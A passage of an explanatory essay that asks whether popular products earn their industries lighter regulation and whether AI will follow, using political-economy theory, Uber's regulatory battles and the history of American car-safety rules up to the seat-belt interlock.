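# Do popular consumer products win industries lighter regulation, and will AI follow?

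## What the claim says and how it can be tested

People who write about business and politics often say that lawmakers treat an industry more gently when voters love its products or depend on them. For example, Google used its own services to lobby Australians against legislation that would have made it pay for news content, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*. Many companies lobby lawmakers, but Google could also reach a large share of voters directly, and it acted on the belief that they would side with a search engine they used every day. If that belief is sound, it should hold for other products too, including the AI assistants that companies now offer free or cheaply.

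Some people worry about how AI's popularity will affect frontier AI safety rules. These are legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, such as risk assessments, outside testing, approval before release or limits on training. They apply to developers, not users, though users may still notice some of their effects, for instance when a new model is delayed.

### The chain

The claim is easier to examine in pieces:

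1. Many people use a product.
2. They come to like it or to need it.
3. This changes what they think of a proposed rule, or how strongly they feel about it.
4. Politicians expect these people to punish them for the rule.
5. Lawmakers or regulators delay the rule, soften it, move it onto users or leave it unenforced.

Any step in this chain can fail. Drivers may love their cars and still want the manufacturer to fit better brakes. Users may dislike a rule, but not enough to change their vote. Politicians may also fear a backlash that would never have come, in which case the product's popularity still protects the industry.

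Popularity here means how much users like a product, judged by what they say about it. Dependence means how hard they would find it to do without the product, whether or not they like it. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) set out the idea of "platform power", the deference politicians show a firm because many consumers rely on it daily. They illustrate the difference between popularity and dependence with Lego and the electricity company. People love Lego but could live without it, whereas they could hardly live without electricity but don't love the company that supplies it. Customers who depend on a monopoly know that it could overcharge them, so they want the state to keep it in check. Dependence without affection can therefore push towards more regulation, and Culpepper and Thelen apply their argument only to firms that consumers both like and depend on.

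Popularity is also hard to measure, because people can rate a product highly and still distrust its maker. In 2018 the polling firm YouGov ranked Facebook fifth in the world for brand health. Early that year, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, and in one poll 56% of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, while 5% named Google, the next most common answer.

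A rule burdens users when they notice a drawback from it, whether a higher price, a delay, a nuisance, a missing feature or the loss of the product. Culpepper and Thelen concede that consumers have, in theory, no reason to oppose a rule that benefits them without reducing their convenience. The most defensible version of the claim therefore applies mainly to rules that burden users.

The effect of public opinion on politicians also depends on intensity and salience. Intensity is how likely a person is to change their vote or contact a politician over an issue, whichever side they take. Salience is how much public attention the issue gets compared with others. A small minority who care intensely can defeat a rule that has 70% support in a poll, especially when its salience is low.

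Regulation counts as lighter if rules come later, demand less, fall on users instead of makers, or go unenforced. In each case, this means lighter than the regulation the same harm would have brought if the product had not been popular, and most of the difficulty is in estimating what that would have been.

A free product may fare differently in politics from a paid one. Paying customers often object to the seller's prices, which can lead them to turn to the state for help. People who search the web for free have no price to object to. Culpepper and Thelen describe the bargain as free use in exchange for data, and people give up data easily. In research they cite on the "privacy paradox", consumers who said in surveys that they liked privacy gave it up for slightly lower prices or more convenience. A rule can also do more visible damage to a free product. A carmaker can include the cost of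 a safety part in a price that buyers already expect to pay, whereas a company that charges nothing must absorb the cost, remove something or begin to charge. On the other hand, people who have never paid for a service have never shown that it is worth much to them, and few of a free product's many contented users may care enough to write a letter to save it.

### Other reasons an industry might escape strict rules

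The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained how an industry can win favours at the public's expense without being popular. When a group gets its way, every member gains, including those who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. That reason gets stronger as the group grows. In an example from Olson's later summary, *collective action* (2008), each member of a group of ten identical members receives a tenth of what his own effort wins for the group, while in a group of a million he receives a millionth. A few large firms will therefore organise where millions of consumers will not. Of the 1,247 organisations in an index of American lobbies for the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Only 6% of American drivers belonged to the American Automobile Association. Olson limited the point to particular industries on matters of special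 importance to them, because business as a whole is also a large group and has the same trouble organising.

Olson's theory explains lenient rules without appealing to popularity, and it also casts doubt on the popularity claim. A product's users, like the people it harms, are the kind of large, scattered group that Olson expected to stay quiet. Fans will have influence only if taking part takes almost no effort, as when a company gives them a ready-made message to send to a legislator, or if politicians fear their votes, since voting requires no organisation.

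Other economists argued that industries also seek regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the design serves the industry. Firms want state subsidies, barriers to new rivals, curbs on substitutes and fixed prices. Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the highways were good. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds on those that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

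If Stigler is right, a strict rule can benefit companies that have to follow it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, whose cost large, established firms can bear far more easily than small innovators. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, a newsletter from the investor Tusk Ventures, similarly advises AI companies to promote standards that, ideally, only their own product meets. So counting rules or grading their strictness will not always show who benefited. Still, an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and Stigler himself allowed for exceptions. One was the heavy taxation of whiskey and playing cards, which counts against the idea that public fondness for a product reliably protects its industry.

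Sam Peltzman, another economist, gave voters a larger part in 1976. Producers are few and have a lot at stake, so they offer a politician more support than consumers do, as *Agency Clientele Relationships* summarises the argument. But the politician also loses support elsewhere, and, in the account of *Interest Groups Antitrust Paradox*, favours the industry only up to the point where the next favour would cost as much support as it brings in. Write M for the politician's support, p for the product's price and π for the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because buyers resent it, and grows with profit, because the industry repays its friends. The politician lets the price rise until

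(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The right-hand side is positive, so dπ/dp is still positive at that point. The industry would earn more at a higher price than the one the politician sets.

In that model, buyers and producers oppose each other over price. A safety rule can put them on the same side. If the rule makes the product more expensive, slower or unavailable, the politician loses support from users as well as the industry, and settles on a weaker rule than industry pressure alone would have produced. This is the popularity claim in Peltzman's terms, and it suggests that popularity more often works alongside organised interests than replaces them.

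The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who pays and who gains. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the 1980 book in which Wilson did so, sets out four kinds of politics:

| | Benefits spread over many | Benefits concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest group politics |

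Safety duties on manufacturers usually count as entrepreneurial because a few companies pay, everyone gains a little, and somebody has to take up the cause, as Ralph Nader did for car safety. Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed serious injuries on cars that manufacturers had designed for style, and General Motors hired a detective agency to look into his private life, as The Nation's *How Ralph Nader Changed America* recounts. When users also feel the burden of a rule, both its burdens and its benefits are widespread, and the politics become majoritarian. A company that tells its customers a rule will ruin the product is trying to bring about that change. Wilson distrusted any single-cause theory, calling it "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease".

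Governments may also regulate an industry lightly because they fear losing jobs and investment. Culpepper and Thelen trace this argument to Charles Lindblom, who in 1982 described a "punishing recoil mechanism" in which firms that dislike a policy invest less or leave, growth and employment suffer, and politicians who foresee this avoid such policies before anyone has threatened them. From the outside, this restraint looks much like fear of angry users. Google and Facebook can help tell the two fears apart because they employ relatively few people for their size.

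Rules may also be light because nobody yet knows of the harm, however customers feel about the product. DeLong reports an objection to Wilson's scheme from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common situation where no one knows how costs and benefits will fall. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, had attracted steady lobbying but little public attention until 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were gathering data through the big internet companies. The outcry helped to strengthen the law. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, study corporate scandals as similar events that can rally support for regulating large technology firms. But a scandal both reveals a harm and raises the salience of the issue, so tighter rules afterwards do not prove that ignorance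 had kept them loose.

### Why the cases are hard to read

Big popular industries tend to have all these advantages together. Consumers like Amazon and rely on it, but it is also a large employer, and its US lobbying spending rose from $2.5 million to roughly $13 million in the five years to 2017. When legislators leave such a company alone, every explanation above fits. Settling the matter would require seeing how legislators treat an Amazon with the same money and payroll but without its customers' attachment, and nobody has observed that counterfactual.

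Causation may also run the other way, from light regulation to popularity. Culpepper and Thelen note that the big platforms created markets and grew to scale before policymakers had regulated them. Light early regulation may have helped make their products cheap, convenient and popular. And if politicians avoid even raising a rule that voters would hate, researchers will have no bill, vote or petition to count in the cases where popularity has its strongest effects.

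Opinion surveys are ambiguous too. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of American adults wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even at some cost to freedom of information, while 39% wanted the government to do it. Culpepper and Thelen read the gap as a sign of trust in the companies. It could just as easily reflect a dislike of government censorship, which someone who doesn't like Facebook might share. Culpepper and Thelen's evidence on political outcomes consists of illustrative cases, and they say platform power is too recent for systematic tests.

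### Comparisons that help

The most useful test compares different rules for the same product. The maker's wealth, workforce and lobbyists stay roughly the same, as does the product's popularity, but the burden on users varies. If popularity itself matters, a rule that users notice should fare worse than one that costs the maker as much but that users don't notice. If only lobbying and jobs matter, the outcome should depend on the cost to the maker, not on how much the rule annoys users. But the rules will also differ in other ways. For example, one that users hardly notice may do less good.

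Researchers can test whether using a product affects opinions about regulating it by comparing users with non-users, but people choose what they use. Those who worry least about privacy may sign up first, and they would have opposed strict privacy rules anyway. Researchers get better evidence by following the same people as they take up a product, or by assigning its use at random.

Opinion about a rule may also change once the rule takes effect. Sometimes people dread a nuisance and then get used to it, in which case politicians who gave way to the early complaints overestimated the danger. In other cases, resentment grows with experience. Comparing opinion before and after is possible only for rules that became law, so it leaves out proposals that failed because the product was popular.

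The remaining test is to compare countries. If people in two countries use and like a product about equally, but one country regulates it much more strictly, popularity alone cannot have determined the result. Institutions may explain the difference. Culpepper and Thelen expect consumers' support to count for less before courts and independent agencies, which are more insulated from voters than legislatures are. Such comparisons can also separate the influence of users from concern about jobs. A country that imports all its cars has no car workers to protect, so if its politicians still avoid rules that drivers dislike, fear of factory closures cannot be the reason.

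## Why politicians hesitate to restrict what voters use every day

Politicians sometimes drop a rule before voters can object to it, because of the reaction they expect. Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power is mainly about where that expectation comes from.

### From daily use to rules nobody proposes

The theory starts with the scale of platforms, which Culpepper and Thelen define as companies that control how large numbers of people get goods, services or information. Amazon connects shoppers with sellers, Uber connects passengers with drivers, and Google connects people with websites and advertisers. A platform has to be big enough that many of a politician's own voters use it, but it need not be a monopoly.

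As a service grows, people come to rely on it. They can use it from their phones at any time, and they begin to plan around it. They stop driving to the shops, or go out for the evening without working out how they will get home. A rule that worsens the service now takes away something they have, whereas a few years earlier it would only have kept them from getting it.

A politician can see the risk of restricting a popular service without hearing from a single user or lobbyist. Culpepper and Thelen ask, "Who wants to be the politician who shuts down my access" to cheap goods that Amazon delivers the next day? A politician who shares that worry may never introduce a bill. Political scientists call this the second face of power: influence over which questions come up at all, rather than over how they are answered.

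Few companies have this advantage, because few are both needed and liked. Americans depended on U.S. Steel but didn't love it or much appreciate what it did for them, so politicians could attack it without upsetting its customers. Amazon is as central to the economy as U.S. Steel was, and its customers are as loyal as Lego's.

Lobbying, by contrast, depends on access to officials, donations and supplying information that legislators lack. Internet companies lobby heavily, spending $50 million in the United States in 2017, three times as much as in 2009. But Culpepper and Thelen argue that these companies already have a political advantage before their lobbyists arrive.

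The threat to withdraw investment is more like the influence of users, since both depend on what politicians expect to happen. But nobody thinks Google would stop investing in its search engine because of a strict rule, so a politician who spares Google such a rule must fear its users' reaction instead.

This difference should affect how companies behave. Most businesses prefer to deal with regulators out of public view, where expertise counts. A company with platform power should sometimes want a public fight, preferably before elected politicians. Facebook tried one in India in 2015 over Free Basics, its free but limited internet service. Opponents said the service violated net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. Facebook spent $45 million on publicity and urged people to write to the telecoms regulator in support. The regulator accused Facebook of trying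 to turn a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against it in February 2016. Culpepper and Thelen expect such defeats before regulators and courts, which don't need users' votes. The case also shows that a company can seek a public fight because it overestimates its popularity.

### How 15 voters can outweigh 60

A politician can rationally fear a product's users even when most voters want to restrict it. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 60 favour a rule, 15 use the product and oppose the rule, and 25 have no view. If 2% of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, a politician who backs the rule gains 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 votes. If 20% of the opponents would switch, she loses 15 × 0.20 = 3 votes. She has a net loss of 1.8 votes, even though the rule has four times as many supporters as opponents.

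Suppose a scandal raises the supporters' rate from 2% to 6%. Backing the rule now gains a politician 3.6 votes and loses 3, so it is worthwhile even though nobody has changed sides. It becomes worthwhile once the supporters' rate passes 5%.

She doesn't know either rate. Polls usually measure how many people are on each side, so she has to guess how strongly they feel from letters, calls and petitions. A company can influence that guess through user mobilisation, which means asking users to write, call, petition or vote against a rule. Tapping a button in an app is weak evidence of how someone will vote. If only 5% of the 15 users would really switch, the rule would lose her 0.75 votes and gain her 1.2, and dropping it because of the messages she received would be a mistake.

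### When users stop taking the company's side

Culpepper and Thelen describe the usual state of opinion about platforms as a "permissive consensus," a term they borrow from research on the European Union. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks had used it to describe Europeans' broad approval of integration, which left their leaders free to strike deals. That freedom shrank after the Maastricht Treaty set up the single currency and so brought Europe into national arguments about public spending and borrowing. Platforms have similar freedom as long as their users enjoy the convenience and see no reason to object.

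A visible conflict between a company's interests and its users' can end the permissive consensus. Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 and the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018 did this by showing people what could happen to the data they were giving up.

The consensus can also end without users losing anything, if they begin to judge the company as citizens. The same person can approach an issue as a consumer who wants convenience or as a citizen who weighs the effects on society. In Denmark, taxi companies suggested that Uber was cheap because its drivers evaded tax. Passengers could like the service and still think that its drivers should pay their taxes. The country's largest union then paid for comic videos about "Poul Uberman", an enthusiastic driver whose colleagues and mother-in-law show him what he is doing to the welfare state. The videos had 2.4 million views in a country of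 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017, after a new law required taximeters and seat sensors in its cars.

Some harms are unlikely to end the consensus in either way. Amazon's fast delivery depends on harsh working conditions, but customers who examine those conditions have to accept part of the blame because they enjoy the low prices. Culpepper and Thelen therefore expect labour issues to rouse users less than privacy does. They also doubt that anger lasts, and they expect any lasting check on platforms to come from courts and competition authorities.

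### What the surveys and experiments support

There is strong evidence that people like these companies. Platforms took five of the top six places in YouGov's 2018 ranking of brands, with Google first and YouTube second. In the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, 74% of respondents that year trusted technology businesses to do what is right. No other industry scored above 62%, and technology's figure had stayed between 73% and 75% since 2014. But the theory also assumes that people depend on the products, which a ranking of popular brands doesn't measure; YouGov's top ten also included Colgate and Lego.

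Survey evidence about regulation is less clear. The 2018 Pew survey covered only false information, so the answers may reflect a dislike of government censorship. When Consumer Reports later asked 3,219 American adults about platforms more generally, 60% supported more government regulation. Most people can evidently admire these companies and still want stricter rules for them. Culpepper and Thelen could still be right, because the 60% may feel less strongly than the users who disagree, but neither survey measured how strongly people felt.

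Culpepper and Thelen rely on an experiment in Japan for the idea that people have two identities. In *Workers or Consumers?* (2015), Naoi and Kume studied attitudes to trade, which can threaten people's jobs while making their shopping cheaper. Prompting people to think as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9% compared with a control group. Because the researchers assigned the prompts, the difference can't be explained by who chose to think as a consumer. But the experiment didn't test attitudes to platforms or safety rules. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Mass Support for Agricultural Protectionism* (2011), Naoi and Kume studied why people in rich countries willingly accept high food prices. Those people buy food too, so shoppers don't always side with whoever offers the lowest price.

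Culpepper and Thelen call their article "primarily conceptual", and some of their political examples fit other theories equally well. In 2011 Amazon financed a campaign for a referendum to overturn a California law that would have made it collect sales tax. Its customers had an obvious interest in avoiding the tax, yet the campaign's slogan, "More Jobs Not Taxes", appealed to fear of lost investment. Amazon called the campaign off when legislators agreed to delay collection for a year.

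Their comparison of Uber with Airbnb, the home-rental platform, is more informative. Uber's passengers mostly live and vote in the city where they ride, while Airbnb's guests vote elsewhere. If politicians fear losing users' votes, they should be tougher on Airbnb, and mayors in several countries have imposed more rules on it. In New York, hotel unions, hotel owners, tenants and housing campaigners jointly ran a $3 million campaign against Airbnb, and its scattered customers were little help. Airbnb has since taken its case to the European Commission, where it can claim to speak for travellers across the continent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because short-term rentals can take homes off the local market, which gives residents a grievance against Airbnb that they don't have against Uber.

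### Uber in New York, Austin and California

Uber is a better test because it fought similar battles in several places and lost some of them. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of its fleet. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes how Uber offered free rides to people who would join a protest at City Hall and added a "de Blasio" button to its app. The button purported to show the service under the mayor's plan, consistently predicted a 25-minute wait, and then directed users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the cap.

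The proposed cap restricted a company's fleet, and passengers might never have connected it with a late car. The button presented it to them as a longer wait, using a figure Uber had chosen. Besides pressure from passengers, the mayor faced opposition from New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo.

In August 2018 the city council passed a one-year freeze on most new licences for ride-hailing cars. Uber carried far more New Yorkers by then than it had when a cap was first proposed in 2015, so reliance alone did not protect the company. Over the same period, the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, traffic had worsened, and several professional drivers had killed themselves after their earnings collapsed. In *The politics of platform capitalism* (2022), a study of Uber in New York, Timo Seidl finds that rules succeed or fail according to whether their supporters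 and opponents can build broad coalitions, and that the stories people tell about an issue affect who joins. This fits the idea that citizens can overrule consumers, and it means that the number of satisfied passengers is a poor guide to whether a rule will pass.

In December 2015, Austin's city council decided to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft backed a petition that forced a referendum on looser rules, spent more than $8 million on the campaign and threatened to leave if they lost. Their opponents had a small fraction of that money. In May 2016, 56% of voters rejected the companies' proposal, and both companies stopped operating in the city.

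Voters there knew they might lose the service, and most still sided with the council. But a referendum puts an intense minority at a disadvantage. In the example above, the 15 users could beat the rule's 60 supporters because few of the 60 would change their vote for a politician over it. In a referendum, all 60 can vote on the rule itself, and strong feelings matter only if they bring more people to the polls.

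The companies got what they wanted a year later, when Governor Greg Abbott signed a statewide law without a fingerprint requirement. The law also stopped cities from setting stricter rules than the state's, The Nation reports. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin. Uber had also pulled out of other Texas cities over local rules, including San Antonio for some months in 2015, so state legislators may have been responding to annoyed passengers as well as lobbyists.

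In 2019 California's legislature passed AB5, a law that would have made many ride-hailing drivers employees, with rights to a minimum wage and unemployment insurance. The law imposed a costly rule on a company that millions of voters used, which doesn't fit well with the theory that politicians hesitate to restrict popular products. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep their drivers as contractors with limited benefits. They spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents. Shortly before the vote, Uber threatened to leave the state, as Good Authority reported. The measure passed in November 2020 with about 59% of the vote.

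Culpepper and Thelen would expect this contrast with Austin. Fingerprint checks were meant to make passengers safer, so Austin voters could suspect that the companies' interests differed from their own. AB5 protected drivers, and passengers could expect higher fares and longer waits as a result. But advertisements had also told Californians that drivers wanted Proposition 22, so some people who voted for it probably thought they were helping drivers. One side also had much more money, so the result can't show how the measure would have done on Uber's popularity alone.

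### Money, legal design and city elites

Several scholars who have studied Uber closely think its customers played a smaller part. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) argues that Uber first enters a market and successfully ignores the existing taxi rules. Politicians then write separate rules for it, mostly on terms it accepts, and leave the old ones in place for taxis. Collier, Dubal and Carter call this "challenger capture" and regard it as a contest between elites. In their account, customers have no power of their own, because the company speaks for them and decides when to call on them.

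Their earlier working paper, *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017), shows how much it matters to have an organiser. Uber fought hardest against rules that threatened its business model by giving drivers employees' rights or restricting the supply of drivers. The drivers had strong grievances over pay cuts and suspensions, but they had no organiser, and most of their protests drew fewer than 30 people and won little. When Illinois legislators passed a bill that Uber disliked, the company organised its passengers by putting a petition in its app, which collected 25,000 signatures in the first hour. Few of those passengers can have had as much at stake as a driver whose pay had just fallen by a fifth.

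This is Olson's argument about large groups, with the app as the organiser they normally lack. Customers' views still matter, because a petition button is useless to a company whose customers don't care. Barry and Pollman note that many companies aren't popular enough to try one. The disagreement is about who sets the agenda. If the company does, its popularity will protect it on the issues it chooses to raise, and users may never hear about rules that would benefit them.

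Barry and Pollman's explanation combines popularity with money and law. They call it "regulatory entrepreneurship" when a company enters a business knowing that it will need different laws and plans from the start to get them. The company starts in a legal grey area and tries to become "too big to ban" before regulators react. By then a ban would close something people already use, and American politics favours the status quo. Users help such a company most if it can recruit them quickly, contact them often, and use their addresses to direct their complaints to the right legislator. It also helps if many users are well off, since laws are more likely to change when high earners want the change.

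Spending helps make a product popular. Uber at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, which it could do because investors covered the losses. If cities yielded to a well-loved service, that spending would be part of the reason, along with the public's affection for it.

Politicians also tend to face several of these pressures at once. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, who spent a weekend answering hundreds of angry emails. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told officials to leave its drivers alone. In Illinois the governor vetoed the bill, but Uber then needed conventional lobbying to stop legislators from overriding him. Public Citizen's *Disrupting Democracy* points out that Uber could credibly threaten to leave a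 city because it had so little invested there, unlike taxi firms, which own fleets and licences in one place. A factory owner can make a similar threat, but passengers would feel much of the loss if Uber left.

When ride-hailing companies lost in a city, they often turned to the state to overrule it. NELP's *Uber State Interference* (2018) traces this tactic back to the tobacco industry and the National Rifle Association. It also links the companies to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation that supplies state legislators with model bills. NELP campaigns for workers' rights and opposes these companies, but the events in Texas fit its account.

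Governments can have their own reasons for giving way. Namberger (2023) argues in *The State of Uberisation* that accounts of disruptive companies and passive governments hide the state's interest in disruption. A mayor who wants cheaper transport, or a reputation for welcoming technology, may be glad to see taxi rules go. Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud (2026) stress that governments can prevent capture as well as permit it, and that they need to give the public a convincing reason for their rules. In the week de Blasio's cap failed, Uber was explaining it to passengers more vividly than he was.

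Broader comparisons have so far tested only parts of the theory. Tzur (2017), in *Uber Über Regulation?*, found that 31 of the 40 largest American cities (77.5%) had approved ride-hailing companies, and that established interest groups limited that acceptance only somewhat. This counts against a simple version of Stigler's theory, which predicts that a small, organised taxi trade would keep its protection. But the newcomers were also organised and rich, and a count of approvals can't separate the effect of their money from the effect of their passengers' support. For Europe, *Platforms' regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe* notes that scholars often invoke platforms' power to disrupt regulation but have rarely tested it systematically.

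National comparisons suggest that popularity helps a company much more in some disputes than in others. In *Regulating Uber* (2018), Thelen compares the United States, Germany and Sweden, which responded to Uber in three very different ways. The conflict centred on a different issue in each country, and the issue affected which groups joined in and on which side. Uber's popularity helped it a great deal where it could present itself as the passenger's ally against a taxi monopoly, as it did in the United States. Danish unions made the argument about tax, and low fares did not answer that objection.

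## Automobiles: rules for makers and rules that drivers feel

Uber's allies and enemies changed from place to place, which makes it hard to isolate the influence of its passengers. American cars allow a better comparison because, over the last century, governments have tried some rules that drivers barely noticed and others that they noticed every time they started the car.

### Cincinnati votes on a speed limiter

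In the early 1920s many city people saw the car as a killer. The historian Peter Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

In 1917 Cincinnati set speed limits of 8 miles per hour in the business district and 15 in residential areas, but motorists generally ignored them. In June 1922 a small committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, announced a petition to require every car operating in the city to have a governor, a mechanical device that stopped it from going faster than 25 miles per hour. About 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the population.

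Car companies fought the measure by writing to motorists, enlisting dealers and local motor clubs, and organising the Detroit manufacturers, according to *Traffic Fatalities* (Dawid, 2012). Some 2,200 individuals and firms gave $7,365.50 to oppose it, Cincinnati Magazine reports. The campaign for it had $1,392.66, all from a manufacturer of barrel stoppers who had once hit a four-year-old boy with his car. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the speed governor. Estate agents predicted that property values would plummet, and opponents took out full-page advertisements warning that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city". Opponents also made the good technical objection that a driver could shift into neutral at the top of a hill and coast down as fast as the wheels allowed.

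In November 1923, Cincinnati voters rejected the speed governor by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Norton cites a *Cincinnati Enquirer* headline that put the defeat at 7 to 1, which fits those figures. Cars killed 103 people in the city in 1923 and 157 in 1929.

Three times as many people had signed the petition as voted for the measure. Some signers may not have been voters, but the gap could also have arisen because signing was easy and the drawbacks became clear only later. It is less clear that affection for cars defeated the proposal. Norton calls the motorists of this era a minority. If they were still a minority in Cincinnati in 1923, many of the people who voted no did not own a car. They may have hoped to buy one, or they may have believed the warnings about lost trade. The opponents had five times as much money as the supporters and the backing of most of the city's institutions, and their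 advertisements emphasized harm to business more than the pleasure of driving.

### How careless people took the blame

The vote alarmed the industry even though it had won. Most people still thought of streets as public spaces where children could play, and judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians. In 1923 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, quoted by the University of Virginia's news site, called a driver's plea of unavoidable accident "the perjury of a murderer". In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs still favoured requiring speed governors and 161 were opposed.

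Norton describes how car dealers, manufacturers and motor clubs, who called themselves "motordom", set out to change what people thought a street was for, partly by using the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so calling pedestrians jaywalkers for crossing mid-block implied that they didn't know how to behave in a city, rather than that they were exercising a right. During safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining what they had done wrong. In Los Angeles, the local automobile club helped bring in a strict pedestrian code in January 1925 and persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club ran publicity. The police then blew whistles at jaywalkers instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh.

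The industry also tried to influence accident statistics. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents and sent back its own analysis of who was at fault. George Graham, who ran the scheme, announced before the first forms came back that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents. In five large newspapers that Norton searched, "jaywalker" and its variants appeared in 119 articles in all the years up to 1922, and 124 times in 1924 alone.

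Motordom was willing to blame bad drivers too, because it feared that the worst of them would lead to rules for everyone. In 1922 the American Automobile Association paid $25 for the best insulting name for a reckless motorist. The winner was "flivverboob", which didn't catch on. Either way, the duty to prevent accidents now lay with people using the street, not the companies that built the cars.

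Popularity only partly explains the favourable rules that cars received. Norton argues that the industry, rather than just the public's love of driving emphasised in older accounts of America's car-centred cities, first had to win cars a legitimate place in the street, against the wishes of many residents. Some of the car's popularity therefore came from favourable rules. But popularity also made such rules easier to win. The Los Angeles club's organiser admitted that pedestrian control was easy to sell to a "motor-minded" population, and Norton allows that the city's pro-car newspaper coverage may have reflected what readers already thought.

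### The law that drivers didn't fight

Four decades later, Ralph Nader's book helped turn attention back to the design of the car. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to him before a Senate subcommittee for having him investigated. Deaths per mile driven had been rising since 1961. *Oversteer* (1985), a critical history of federal policy on cars published in *Regulation*, attributes the rise partly to young people in powerful cars, cheap petrol and economic growth.

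Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act with no votes against it in either chamber, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. A new federal agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put 19 initial standards into force. One required lap and shoulder belts in all new cars.

The manufacturers had money, a huge workforce and a product that most families used daily, but they still got a regulator with power over how they designed it. They resented it for years. The Ford executive Lee Iacocca told President Nixon in a secretly taped meeting that "Safety has really killed all of our business," as quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. Neither the simple claim that popular products win lighter regulation nor a theory based on lobbying or jobs alone can explain the Act.

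The Act required very little of drivers. Its standards applied to new cars, so nobody had to alter a car they already owned. Manufacturers did the work and included the cost in the car's price. Drivers who disliked the new belts could leave them unfastened, and most did. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study that Congress requested, describes advertising campaigns of the late 1960s and early 1970s that did almost nothing to change this. General belt use was only 12 to 15% when the government tried a stronger measure.

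A rule that drivers can ignore is easy to pass, but a seat belt protects only the people who wear it. The American death rate still fell, from 5.50 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.07 in 2014. *Federal Regulation Saves Millions Of Lives* (Center for Study of Responsive Law, 2016) credits the federal programme. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, is more cautious, because NHTSA's own research suggests that other causes would have produced much of the fall anyway.

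### The car that wouldn't start

To protect people who didn't wear seat belts, NHTSA preferred devices that worked automatically, mainly air bags. Early air bags met resistance, so in 1972 the agency let manufacturers instead install a buzzer and flashing light that ran for at least a minute if anyone in front was unbelted. Drivers defeated the buzzer by knotting the belt or buckling it behind them. From 15 August 1973, new cars without automatic protection needed an interlock, which let the engine start only after the driver and any front-seat passenger had sat down and then either fastened their belts or pulled them out more than four inches.

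It worked, at least at first. Leon Robertson's observers recorded belt use by drivers at 138 sites in and around six American cities:

| Cars observed | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972 models, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972 models, buzzer and light | 25% |
| 1973 models, buzzer and light | 28% |
| 1974 models, interlock | 59% |

NHTSA's count in 19 cities found 67% belt use in cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in the previous year's models. Among cars of similar age, belt use roughly doubled. People often compare the interlock figure of about 60% with the general figure of 12 to 15%, which makes it look as if belt use quadrupled. The gain shrank as owners disconnected the system.

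NHTSA had some warning of this. In its one trial, with rental cars, drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and on about half with only a buzzer. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. That was easy to do. A North Carolina firm sold new owners a gadget called Belt-Mate for $4.98, pointing out that a briefcase or a bag of groceries on the front seat could stop the car from starting until somebody buckled it in. In NHTSA's *FMVSS Interpretation* (1974), an agency lawyer told a congressman that selling the gadget was probably legal because the agency's authority over a car ended when the first buyer took it home.

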